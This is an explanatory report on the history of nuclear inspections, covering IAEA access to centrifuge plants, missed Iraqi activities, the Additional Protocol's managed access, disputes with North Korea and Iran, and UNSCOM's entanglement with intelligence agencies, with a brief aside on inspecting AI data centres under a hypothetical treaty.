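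This protects the state's military secrets almost completely, but the agency cannot check where the material is in the meantime. Some submarine reactors run on highly enriched uranium, which a state could use in a bomb without much further processing. If the state diverted the fuel, the agency might not find out from its own inspections until the material was due to return, possibly many years later.

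### Why centrifuge plants were harder

Most nuclear plants use well-known technology, so an inspector is unlikely to learn much by walking through them. Plants that enrich uranium with centrifuges are different. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed, which partly separates uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Each machine separates them only slightly, so operators connect large numbers of machines with pipes to form a "cascade". Companies want to keep the machines' design from competitors, and governments want to keep it from any country that might use it to make a bomb.

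Inspectors cannot check an enrichment plant properly by measuring only what enters and leaves. The operator could rearrange the pipes, or pass enriched uranium through the machines again, to produce material suitable for a weapon. If the operator secretly brought in undeclared uranium and took the product away, the accounts of declared material would still balance.

When IAEA inspectors asked to enter the enrichment plant at Almelo, in the Netherlands, its operators refused. A former IAEA negotiator describes the refusal in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from PNNL, an American government laboratory. In the negotiator's view, inspectors who stayed outside could not assure anyone that the plant was not enriching uranium beyond the level it had declared.

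According to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), disagreements over access to cascades and other sensitive areas held up a standard inspection approach for more than a decade. In November 1980 the six countries with centrifuge technology (the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia) began a joint project to develop one, with the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands already had a treaty on enriching uranium together, but they spent much of the first year trying to reconcile their positions. By late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own agreement with the inspectors about the plant at Almelo.

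*Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), an American study for the project, examined how much access inspectors would need at a plant planned for Portsmouth, Ohio. It compared the main floor of the cascade buildings with the side bays, the overhead cranes, the roof and possible openings in the walls. Access to the main floor would give inspectors the most information relevant to safeguards but also expose the most technology.

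They considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations, purposes and ways of using the equipment, and reduced them to ten possible strategies. In the most open strategy, inspectors would carry radiation detectors among the machines between once a week and once a month. Other strategies would rely mainly on detectors on the roof or behind openings in the wall. Inspectors would seldom go inside, but they might occasionally have to enter to confirm that the plant still matched the method's assumptions.

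Gordon and colleagues also considered having a plant employee carry a camera around the building on a route the inspector dictated. They rejected this idea because plant staff would control the camera and could mislead the inspector about the camera's location or what it was showing. Fixed cameras looked more promising because the inspector would know where they were.

In February 1983 the six countries and the two inspectorates chose "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascade halls, together with regular checks outside them. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) presents this as the best solution for commercial plants in NPT countries without nuclear weapons. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* reports that all the countries with centrifuge technology were to apply it equally, so no company would gain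 an advantage by hiding more than its competitors.

Limiting visits reduces how much inspectors can learn, and giving no warning makes a violation harder to hide. Suppose an operator needs 30 days to make highly enriched uranium and put the pipes back. If inspectors arrive on 12 random days a year, the chance that at least one visit falls in that period is 1 − (335/365)¹², or about 64%. With four visits it is about 29%. These numbers are illustrative and assume that inspectors get in before the operator can hide the evidence and that they recognise what they see.

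Inside the centrifuge hall, an inspector can see the rows of machines and the pipes that connect them. She can compare the pipes with the design that the state declared, look for extra places to add or remove uranium, and hold a radiation detector against a pipe to check for highly enriched uranium. She can do all of this without seeing inside a centrifuge. Durst and colleagues reported in 2009 that operators or governments usually still forbade video cameras in the halls. Sensitive photographs and drawings typically stay at the plant, in a locked enclosure that both the state and the IAEA have sealed. These arrangements reduce the risk of espionage but do not remove it, because the inspector may remember the hall's layout.

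### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq showed how little inspectors could learn about activities that a state did not declare. It had joined the NPT, and the IAEA regularly checked its declared material. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had also been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme.

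Iraq ran part of its nuclear weapons programme at the Al Tuwaitha nuclear research centre, which the inspectors already visited. It had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory there. In other buildings on the site, some next door to the inspected ones, its scientists separated plutonium, tested equipment for enriching uranium and worked on a component that starts the chain reaction in a bomb. Under INFCIRC/153, the inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings.

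Rosenthal and colleagues point out that Iraq properly declared the uranium concentrate it had bought from Niger and Portugal, and did not misuse it. Iraq also produced more than 100 tons of its own concentrate at Al Qaim for the secret programme. It did not have to report this concentrate, because full safeguards start only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. The safeguards also did not cover workshops that made centrifuge parts, because they handled no nuclear material.

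Iraq was also building large plants that it did not yet have to declare. A state had to give the IAEA the design of a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when the plant could be almost finished. In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors decided that states should inform the agency as soon as they chose to build a plant.

Protecting secrets explains only some of these failures. Limiting inspectors to strategic points kept them out of the neighbouring buildings at Al Tuwaitha, but the rules on uranium concentrate came partly from a wish to keep safeguards affordable and focus on the most dangerous material. The agency also made little use of the powers it had. INFCIRC/153 allowed it to request a "special inspection" elsewhere if it considered the state's information inadequate, but officials came to see such a request as confrontational, and the director general would have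 needed a compelling case to put to the Board.

To request an inspection away from Al Tuwaitha, the IAEA would also have had to know where to look. Before the war, at least one government suspected the site at Al Tarmiya, where Iraq was enriching uranium. Other countries were intercepting equipment Iraq was trying to buy for its centrifuges, but they gave the agency no evidence that would have led it to a particular place. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have followed up the suspicion about Al Tarmiya even if it had known about it. In 1997 the IAEA's member states agreed on the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to every building on a declared nuclear site and lets them ask to visit other places.

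## What happens when inspectors ask to enter a site the state calls secret?

The Additional Protocol is a voluntary supplement to a state's safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it tells the IAEA much more about its nuclear industry. Inspectors come closer to the state's other secrets when they check this information, so the protocol includes rules on what the state may hide. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* lists 144 states with a protocol in force at the end of 2025 and twelve that had signed one without bringing it into force, including Iran, which signed in 2003.

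### Wider declarations, wider access

The new declarations cover much of what the IAEA had missed in Iraq. A state must describe every building on a nuclear site and supply a map. It must also report its uranium mines, large stocks of uranium concentrate, research on the production of nuclear fuel, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuge rotor tubes, even if they hold no nuclear material. A government with a secret programme can still lie, but it has to keep more false statements consistent with satellite images and other governments' reports.

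The agency checks these declarations through complementary access, which is the right to visit places beyond the strategic points in declared plants. Negotiators chose the name because it sounded less confrontational than "special inspection", according to Hirsch (2004), in *The IAEA Additional Protocol*. The agency may not work through a declaration systematically and visit everything on it. What inspectors may do depends on the kind of place:

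| Place | Reason for the visit | Minimum notice | Can the state offer something else? | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any building on a declared nuclear site | To confirm that nothing undeclared is there | 24 hours, or two if inspectors are already inspecting the site | No | Look, measure radiation, take environmental samples |
| Uranium mines, and stores of material outside normal safeguards | The same | 24 hours | No | The same, and also count and sample the material and read records |
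| Declared factories and laboratories without nuclear material | To resolve a question about the declaration | 24 hours | Yes, if it is unable to give access | Look, measure radiation, take environmental samples, read production and shipping records |
| Anywhere else | To resolve a question about the declaration | 24 hours | Yes, including access to a neighbouring place | Take environmental samples, and look around only if the results leave the question open |

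Hirsch explains that a state can claim to be "unable" to give access only if doing so would break one of its fundamental laws, such as a constitutional protection for private property. Military bases have no general exemption. Kerr and Nikitin (2017), in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, note that the IAEA may enter them under both the protocol and the older agreements.

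To take environmental samples, an inspector wipes small squares of fabric over walls, floors, machinery and drains and seals them in plastic bags, as SIPRI's *Environmental sampling in Iran* (2016) describes. A laboratory then searches the fabric for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. Their composition can show the uranium's enrichment level, which may contradict the state's declaration even if the equipment has gone. The samples reveal very little about a machine's shape or a building's layout, so a state can often allow sampling where it would not allow a camera.

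### What each side wanted

A committee of IAEA member states negotiated the protocol between July 1996 and April 1997. One argument was about how much notice inspectors should have to give. At the first meetings, the agency's staff said that an inspector in a control room who asked what was behind a door should not have to wait until the next day. Egypt later asked for at least 48 hours everywhere, and Syria and Saudi Arabia then suggested as many as 72, because inspectors and their equipment had to pass through each country's entry procedures. Rosenthal and colleagues report that in field trials, inspectors had reached other places on a site within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. Germany proposed the compromise that became the basis of the final text, with a day's notice in most cases and two hours or less on a site where inspectors were already working.

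Germany also pressed hard for managed access, which lets the host hide or limit access to things unrelated to the inspection, provided the inspectors can still answer their question. It was especially concerned about centrifuge designs, because an inspector who learned how to build a centrifuge could help another country make a bomb. Keeping those designs secret therefore served the purpose of the treaty. But Germany also wanted to protect all "classified" information, and the Netherlands objected that a state could then classify whatever it liked. Australia had suggested "national security" as a reason for limiting access, but later had reservations because governments could interpret the phrase in many ways. The United States warned against letting states manage access to everything, and said its own inspections with the former Soviet Union had shown that inspectors could do their work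 while the host protected its secrets.

The committee agreed in Article 7 that a state may ask for managed access for three reasons: to stop the spread of knowledge useful for making nuclear weapons, to meet requirements for safety or physical protection (such as guards and locks), or to protect commercial secrets. Military secrecy in general is not one of them. The arrangements must still let the agency do what is necessary to provide "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

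The state decides which of its information is commercially sensitive, and the agency decides what its inspectors need to do. Greece wanted Article 7 to state the agency's role, but the chairman thought this unnecessary because everyone already understood it. The rule is therefore in the minutes and not in the treaty. Rosenthal and colleagues also found nothing in the record on how a host and an inspector could agree on special arrangements within two hours.

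### A managed visit

Suppose inspectors at a fuel plant notice a workshop that is missing from the site map. The company says it is developing a new manufacturing process there and does not want outsiders to see it. The inspectors submit a written request that gives their reasons and lists what they plan to do. The state asks for managed access, and the inspectors agree to enter in two hours.

The company's staff use the time to put away papers, log off computers and cover the new machines with sheets. They also plan a route that avoids the most sensitive part of the room. They might ask that only one inspector enter some areas. The United States and the IAEA agreed on a list of such measures for American sites. Under that list, the host can also restrict instruments and samples to the purpose of the visit. For example, an inspector looking for uranium can use a radiation detector but doesn't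 need a device that analyses the alloys in the machines.

Inside, the inspectors look around, take radiation readings and collect wipe samples from the floor and the ventilation grilles. A sheet covers something three metres high, and they cannot tell whether it is the company's new press or part of an enrichment machine. The company refuses to remove the sheet, but it has to offer another way to answer the question. It could let the inspectors measure the object from outside, hold a detector against the sheet and take a sample from underneath. It could also show them the delivery records, or allow one inspector to look behind the sheet for a minute without a camera.

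If the inspectors are still not satisfied, the agency must give the state an opportunity to explain before it draws a conclusion. The agency reports its activities within 60 days, and any results on an open question within 30 days of establishing them. It can also ask to return, request a special inspection or take the matter to its Board of Governors, but it cannot force its way in or remove the sheet itself.

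The company in this example can refuse to show its process, and the state can turn away individual inspectors, as it can under the older agreements. Iran did so in January 2007, when it objected to 38 inspectors it had previously accepted and turned down ten proposed replacements. But the state may not leave the workshop out of its declaration on the grounds that it is secret, or use managed access to prevent the inspectors from answering their question.

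### The American exclusion

These limits on secrecy apply to states without nuclear weapons. The five states that the NPT allows to have them chose which parts of the protocol to accept. The United States accepted every measure, while China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their dealings with states without nuclear weapons, according to Rosenthal and colleagues.

The United States accepted the Additional Protocol partly to persuade other countries to do the same. Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain had resisted its efforts to strengthen the draft, and complained that the protocol would not apply to the Americans. President Bill Clinton broke the deadlock by promising to apply the measures in the United States as fully as its position under the NPT allowed. In 1998 his government signed a protocol that contained the whole model text and one important addition, the national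 security exclusion.

The exclusion lets the United States keep inspectors away from any activity of direct national security significance, and from any place or information connected with it. In 2002 the American ambassador to the IAEA, Kenneth Brill, wrote to the agency that the United States alone would decide when to use this right and that nobody could challenge the decision. The United States intended to make "full and repeated use" of the exclusion and of managed access. It would declare only activities to which it could give inspectors enough access, and would not allow environmental sampling at any current or former nuclear weapons production site. A senior official, Linton Brooks, assured the Senate that this was "not a national inconvenience exception", but the agency cannot check how the United States uses the exclusion.

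American law also protects companies during visits the government does allow. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for complementary access*, the government must give the owner written notice of the purpose of the visit, the reason for choosing the site, the planned activities and the inspectors' names. Inspectors may not see prices, personnel files, patent data or research data unless the protocol requires it. If the owner does not consent within four hours, officials seek a warrant. A government team accompanies the inspectors throughout, and its leader decides whether each request is consistent with the protocol. The inspectors cannot take away a document, photograph or sample without the team's consent.

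The exclusion does little harm to the NPT, since the treaty lets the United States keep its nuclear weapons. Hirsch counted only 18 IAEA inspections in the United States between 1980 and 2004, although more than 250 plants were eligible. Under a treaty that limited American and Chinese AI, however, those two countries would be the main ones to inspect. If both kept a similar exclusion, each could keep inspectors out of the data centres that most worried the other.

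### North Korea's two sites

North Korea had already refused the IAEA entry to sites that it called military. Its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. In its first declaration, it reported that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. The agency's samples suggested that it had done so several times. The declared plutonium did not match the waste that inspectors tested, which suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium and waste that they had not seen. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, compared the two to mismatched gloves. In a briefing to the Security Council, he acknowledged that the analysis could not show whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing (IAEA 1993).

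The agency looked for the waste because it is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Another party, which Blix did not name, told the agency about suspicious places at the Yongbyon nuclear centre. In September 1992 two IAEA officials visited one of them. Their hosts told them the building had one storey, and they saw some military equipment inside. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed a second place, laid out like the waste store at Al Tuwaitha in Iraq, being covered with earth, trees and shrubs.

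Blix first asked for an informal visit because he thought North Korea would find it easier to accept. When that failed, he formally requested a special inspection of both places on 9 February 1993. The agency had never before requested one at an undeclared site. North Korea replied that both places were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work. Later that month, the Board of Governors examined the pictures in a closed meeting and supported Blix. A former IAEA official recalled in PNNL's interviews that images showing the waste area disappearing under grass and trees were enough to convince the board.

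On 10 March North Korea said it could not receive inspectors during a military exercise in South Korea, which it called a state of "semi-war". Two days later it announced that it would leave the NPT. In Blix's account, the agency first offered on 19 March, a week after the announcement, to discuss ways of protecting military secrets at the sites. It repeated the offer in April, but North Korea would not discuss a special inspection on any terms. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) records that in September North Korea demanded an apology for an inspection request that it said came from "false information from the third country". The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that by November North Korea was also keeping inspectors from returning to plants they had routinely checked. An agreement with the United States in 1994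 eased the crisis but postponed the question of the two sites, and the special inspection never took place.

An earlier offer of managed access might have helped, but North Korea's behaviour suggests that it was protecting more than military equipment. It rejected the inspection without asking how inspectors would conduct it, and someone buried one of the sites while the agency was asking questions. The strongest evidence came from samples that inspectors took at declared plants, and it would have been just as strong if both sites had really been military.

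### Who took the samples at Parchin?

Iran admitted inspectors to Parchin, a large military complex near Tehran, but restricted what they could see. In early 2005 the agency was interested in four areas there. Iran let it choose one and asked it to visit as few buildings as possible, and the agency chose five buildings. In *IAEA Safeguards*, Goldschmidt (2008), a former head of the agency's safeguards department, explains that it accepted a voluntary "visit" instead of demanding complementary access because Parchin was undeclared, so under the protocol inspectors could at first have taken samples but not looked around.

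In November 2011 the IAEA published information from some of its member states that Iran had built a large explosion chamber at the Parchin complex (Kelley 2015, *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin*). Such a chamber could have been used to test explosives for a nuclear weapon. Iran called the intelligence a fabrication. Inspectors had not been to this part of the complex, and from early 2012 satellite pictures showed extensive building work there. Iran did not let inspectors in until September 2015, after it had reached a nuclear deal with six world powers and agreed separately with the IAEA on how to settle questions about its past nuclear work.

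At Iran's Parchin military site, Iranian staff rather than inspectors wiped the surfaces for the environmental samples. Diplomats said Iran had made this a condition of any investigation there (Associated Press, *UN agency*, 2015). Western diplomats had told Reuters that IAEA experts would be present to watch (*Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site*), but Iran's envoy to the agency, Reza Najafi, said no inspector had entered Parchin to take samples or supervise (The Times of Israel, *Iran*). *Iran Submits Samples from Parchin to IAEA* (Erdbrink and Sanger, 2015) reported that the agency had monitored the work with video, still cameras and satellite positioning. That report and Najafi's statement could both be true if the monitoring was remote.

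Yukiya Amano, the agency's director general, defended the procedure in *IAEA Director General's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*. He said the agency had sometimes let states' representatives help in this way before, and could confirm that the samples were authentic and came from the places it had chosen. Outsiders could not check this because the arrangement with Iran was confidential. The 1981 study of the American enrichment plant had rejected a camera carried by plant staff because they could mislead the inspector. Fixed procedures and satellite positioning reduce that problem, but the inspector still cannot notice a drain in the corner, for example, and decide to wipe that instead.

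Amano and a colleague then went to Parchin themselves on 20 September and found the building empty, with signs of recent renovation. In its final assessment that December, the agency concluded that the samples and satellite pictures did not support Iran's account of what the building was for, according to The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*. The agency had also established that the suspected chamber was not in the main building. The samples contained two particles of apparently processed uranium. American officials later said these probably came from past weapons work, according to FDD's *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016), a memo from a think tank critical of the deal. Two particles are very little evidence, and the agency never established what had happened in the building.

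### The 24-day limit

Unlike the Additional Protocol, Iran's 2015 deal with the six powers set a timetable for disputes over access. If the IAEA suspected undeclared activity somewhere, it first had to explain its concern and let Iran respond, with no deadline for this exchange. If the answers were unsatisfactory, the agency could request access, and Iran could propose another way to resolve the matter. The two then had 14 days to agree.

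If they failed, the question went to a commission of Iran, the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. The commission had seven days to advise on what Iran should do, and needed five of its eight votes to do so. Iran then had three days to comply, for a total of 24 days from the request. The United States and the Europeans had five votes between them, so Iran could not block a decision even with Russian and Chinese support. If Iran still refused, the other parties could start a process that would restore United Nations sanctions.

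The five votes depended on the United States staying in the deal, but it left in 2018. The deal has since collapsed, and in 2025 and 2026 Iran accused the inspectors of helping its enemies.

### Does delay let a cheat escape?

Critics of managed access argue that it gives a cheat time to remove the evidence, and Iran's record offers some support. In February 2003 the IAEA asked to visit a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, where it suspected enrichment work. In March Iran let inspectors into part of the site but said it had no keys to one building. Inspectors gained full access in May but could not take samples until August, by which time Iran had considerably altered the premises. At Lashkar Ab'ad, Iran dismantled a pilot plant for enriching uranium with lasers and moved the equipment away in May 2003, the same month the agency first mentioned the site. Inspectors did not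 get in until August.

The usual reply is that nuclear material leaves traces that are hard to remove, and Kalaye supports this too. Despite six months of delay and the alterations, the samples contained particles of enriched uranium that did not match what Iran had declared. A 24-day delay would probably not have prevented detection there. But Goldschmidt points out that much of the work on a nuclear weapon, such as testing explosives, building electronics and running computer simulations, needs no nuclear material. That work leaves no uranium traces, and 24 days is long enough to remove a computer. At Parchin, Iran had more than three years. Its changes to the site did not clear it of suspicion, but Amano said that they had undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened there.

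Defenders of managed access also argue that a refusal is evidence of a violation. How strong that evidence is depends on how often honest states refuse. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 suspicious sites hide a violation, that violators refuse entry 80% of the time and that honest states refuse 20% of the time. Inspectors would then meet 16 refusals from violators and 16 from honest states, so a refusal would raise the chance of a violation from 20% to 50%. If honest states had no way to protect their secrets and refused 60% of the time, there would be 48 honest refusals, and a refusal would raise the chance only to 25%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a benefit that critics of managed access overlook. When honest states can admit inspectors and still protect their secrets, they refuse less often, so a refusal is stronger evidence of a violation.

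States that are complying with a treaty sometimes refuse to admit inspectors. The operators at Almelo kept them out of their centrifuge plant to protect its technology, and the United States reserves the right to close sites where it is breaking no commitment. A government may also fear that inspectors will pass on what they see, the reason Iraq gave for restricting access to its presidential sites in the 1990s. A refusal therefore more strongly suggests a violation when the agency has independent evidence of one and has offered reasonable protection for the site's secrets, as the agency eventually did in North Korea.

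Even strong evidence has little effect if nobody acts on it. In May 1993 the Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. Goldschmidt observes that states in this position hope one of the Council's five permanent members will veto serious sanctions. He proposed that the Council commit in advance to act whenever the IAEA found a state in violation and asked for help. The Council would order the state to give inspectors wider access, including to military sites, with managed access where necessary. If the state still refused, it would have to stop enriching uranium and separating plutonium until the suspension was lifted. If it ignored that order too, every other country would have to stop supplying it with weapons.

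## What happened when inspectors were used, or accused of being used, as spies?

The Security Council once gave inspectors the kind of backing Goldschmidt wanted. In April 1991, it created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Economic sanctions would continue until the weapons were gone. Iraq had just lost the Gulf War and had little choice but to accept.

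Iraq began hiding equipment at once. Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999), an American television documentary, shows how an early nuclear team arrived at a military base without warning and photographed trucks leaving by another gate with calutrons, huge magnets that can enrich uranium. That September the same team's leader, David Kay, found an archive of plans for a nuclear weapon in a Baghdad office building. When the inspectors refused to hand over their photographs of the documents, Iraqi officials kept them in the car park for four days, and gave way only after the United States threatened force.

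UNSCOM wanted aerial photographs and intercepted messages to find what Iraq was hiding, but the UN could not produce them. The United States lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane. UNSCOM then needed people to interpret the photographs, and nearly everyone who could do so worked for an intelligence agency. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, recruited Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer. With Ekeus's permission, Ritter took U-2 photographs to Israel, where analysts could sometimes tell him who worked in a building or what kind of cargo went in. In return, the Israelis saw American pictures of Iraq.

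Governments that helped UNSCOM learned from it even when everyone kept to the rules. Ekeus set some limits. In 1991 he discovered that American team leaders were reporting their findings directly to Washington, and he stopped them. But Kay told Frontline that accepting governments' help had always been "a bargain with the devil", because intelligence agencies would sooner or later use the access for their own work.

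### The scanners and the antennas

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled to Jordan and told inspectors how much Iraq had concealed. UNSCOM responded with an operation called Shake the Tree. Ritter's team would arrive at a site unannounced, and a U-2 would photograph anything that moved nearby while inspectors used scanners to listen to the short-range radios Iraqi officials used to direct the concealment. The CIA supplied equipment and people. Ekeus and his successor, Richard Butler, both knew about the scanners.

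These scanners also picked up information that had nothing to do with forbidden weapons, because the Special Security Organization, which hid material from the inspectors, also guarded Saddam. The Clinton administration confirmed in January 1999 that it had installed equipment to intercept the security services' coded radio messages, and said UNSCOM had asked for it. Washington gave Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the parts of the intercepts that concerned disarmament and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Officials argued that Iraq was to blame for using the same people to guard its weapons and its president. Ritter complained that UNSCOM no longer knew what the Americans were collecting.

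The other operation used UNSCOM's cameras. Starting in 1993, UNSCOM installed video cameras at Iraqi factories and laboratories, eventually more than 300. At first, inspectors had to drive out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations that American technicians had built. *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* (1999), an article by Gellman in The Washington Post, reported that the technicians were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in the relays and placed some of them near important points in the Iraqi army's communications network. The antennas intercepted microwave signals between commanders and their troops in the field, which aircraft and satellites could not easily pick up.

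Gellman based this account on documents and anonymous government employees. One official said Washington wanted its own access to Iraqi military communications because it could not rely on a multinational body to keep operating. Officials had considered the risk of discrediting arms inspections but decided that discovery was unlikely. They did not tell Ekeus or Butler, but the CIA reportedly told Duelfer so that UNSCOM's headquarters would not interfere. The intercepted messages were of no use to the inspectors, one of whom said UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps.

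| | Scanners | Antennas in the camera relays |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Radio messages about hiding weapons | Ordinary military communications |
| Did UNSCOM's chairmen know? | Yes | Reportedly not |
| Who kept the results? | UNSCOM received part, Washington kept the rest | Washington |
| US government's position | Confirmed | Neither confirmed nor denied |

Before the article appeared, the US government had denied the accusation. In January 1999 a senior official told reporters the United States had not put people on UN teams to act as its agents. In late February a State Department spokesman said charges of espionage made sense only as propaganda for Saddam. When Gellman asked about the antennas, spokesmen for the White House, the CIA, the Pentagon and the State Department would not repeat the denial. James Rubin of the State Department would neither confirm nor deny the story, but said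 Iraq was a unique case that need not set a precedent for other inspections.

Ekeus at first thought the story could not be true. The relays stood in the open and Iraqi counterintelligence agents often took them apart, so he thought they would have noticed anything unusual. His objection is reasonable, but relay stations already have antennas, and an extra one might not have looked suspicious. By April he was telling Frontline that whoever ordered the operation had shown "a fatal lack of judgment". Butler said more cautiously that it would have been wrong if it had happened.

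Some details in the article suggest that other people noticed the transmissions. UNSCOM's technical staff detected unexplained bursts of radio signals when U-2s flew over. An Iranian agent in Baghdad told Tehran that the Americans might be eavesdropping from the UN's Baghdad headquarters. Britain intercepted his message and asked the United States about it in May 1997, but reportedly got no explanation. These details come from the same unnamed sources, so they are not independent confirmation.

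### Did inspections help to choose bombing targets?

Iraq stopped inspections in August 1998 and ended the monitoring of its factories in October. UNSCOM's staff left Baghdad in December, immediately before the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days without the Security Council's approval. Three weeks later The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that information obtained through UNSCOM had helped the United States choose its targets. Their sources worked in the office of the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan.

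Ritter, who had resigned in August, gave the example of a barracks at Tikrit that belonged to the Special Republican Guard, one of the units that protected Saddam. He said US military briefers had shown a photograph of it, and that the bombs had hit the two places where the commander and Saddam's bodyguards slept. He said nobody had known about the site until his team discovered it, so the information must have come from the inspection. Butler strongly doubted this and did not think Ritter could know. He replied that the Pentagon had a great many sources and would be unlikely to rely on any one of them for something so serious.

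Ritter could not have known everything Washington had learned from satellites, defectors and other spies. But the people who chose the targets could have learned where the sleeping quarters were without any secret operation. The senior official who denied in January that American agents were on the UN teams also said that the government questioned American inspectors after they finished their work. A member of Ritter's team could have described the barracks then. Neither side has published evidence that settles the matter.

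Iraq had already shut the inspectors out when the reports of spying appeared, so the reports did not cause the breakdown, but they made it much harder to send UNSCOM back. Several of Ritter's former colleagues blamed him for this. Kay said that talk of intelligence operations had distracted attention from the real problem, which was Iraq's behaviour.

### Why did Iraq obstruct the inspectors?

Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying for years, and the United States had treated the accusation as an excuse. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz later concluded that Saddam obstructed inspections in the late 1990s mainly to protect himself. His evidence includes Iraqi documents and recordings of Saddam's meetings, which American-led forces captured after the 2003 invasion. Coe and Vaynman, who rely on his work, report that in some recordings Saddam and senior officials discussed whether giving in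 to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Iraq's leaders had reason to worry, because the United States was secretly helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used visits to communicate with people planning a coup. Inspectors wanted to enter the presidential palaces because they were big enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. Inspectors also wanted to question officers of the Special Security Organization because it ran the concealment, but these officers knew how it protected him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind.

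Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had forbidden weapons. Some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might also be protecting his regime, but their suggestion had little influence. After the invasion, an American-led search team, the Iraq Survey Group, found no stockpiles. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although Saddam intended to restart them once sanctions ended.

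Iraq had lied about its biological weapons for years, so a nervous leader was not the whole explanation for its behavior. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors in 2002 and 2003, suggested in *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*, a June 2003 interview in Arms Control Today, that Iraq might also have wanted others to think it had such weapons. He thought pride was another reason, as Iraqi officials had sometimes argued about whether five or ten inspectors could enter a house that turned out to be empty. Saddam may also have decided that the sanctions would stay whatever he did. Koblentz's explanation accounts better than these for where the obstruction took place, since pride and bluffing would have led Iraq to obstruct inspections of factories as much as palaces.

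Coe and Vaynman go further. They argue that if inspections had been harmless to Saddam, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive ones, the United States could have satisfied itself that the weapons were gone, and there would have been no war. This is harder to believe. Blix said that Iraq never refused his inspectors access to a site in 2002 and 2003, and the United States invaded anyway. His inspectors had not accounted for everything, so fuller cooperation might have changed American officials' minds, but by then many of them also wanted Saddam removed for other reasons.

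### How the UN tried to separate inspectors from governments

In January 1999 the Security Council set up a panel, chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim, to review Iraq's disarmament. Fourteen of its twenty members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA. The panel wanted inspections to continue and, if anything, become more intrusive. But it also advised UNSCOM to use UN employees instead of experts on loan from governments wherever possible, and to use monitoring only to carry out the Council's resolutions, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

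In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under Blix. A UN plan for the new body made its staff international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government. UNMOVIC was to recruit them from as many parts of the world as possible. These rules dealt with divided loyalty, UNSCOM's most obvious weakness, but they could not prevent an inspector from secretly working for a government. The technicians who reportedly hid the antennas had already deceived the UN about whom they worked for.

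UNMOVIC still needed help from intelligence agencies. Iraq did not let it in until November 2002, and Blix asked the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, for information about where to look. By January, several governments had suggested as many sites as he wanted, but the inspectors found something at only three, and none of it involved weapons of mass destruction. One tip led to documents, some of them confidential, that an Iraqi scientist might simply have taken home.

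Blix wanted information to flow one way, from governments to UNMOVIC. He said afterwards that UNMOVIC had worked with the intelligence agencies but had been independent of them. UNSCOM had offered Israel a share of its findings in return for tips, but UNMOVIC made the agencies no such offer. A government could still learn a little by watching which of its suggestions the inspectors followed up and by reading their reports to the Security Council. This was far less than it could have learned from a listening station or from questioning a newly returned inspector.

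Blix thought many of the bad tips came from defectors, whose stories intelligence professionals treat with caution. Inspectors who rely on governments for leads can also end up searching wherever those governments want to look. UNMOVIC could limit this danger by also choosing sites itself and by checking each tip before drawing a conclusion.

### How the IAEA guards what it learns

The IAEA had worked under similar staff rules since it was founded in 1957. Its statute forbids staff to seek or accept instructions from anyone outside the agency, or to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. The agency is supposed to recruit from as many countries as it can while giving priority to competence. Governments also lend it specialists whom they pay themselves, so they still have some influence over its staff.

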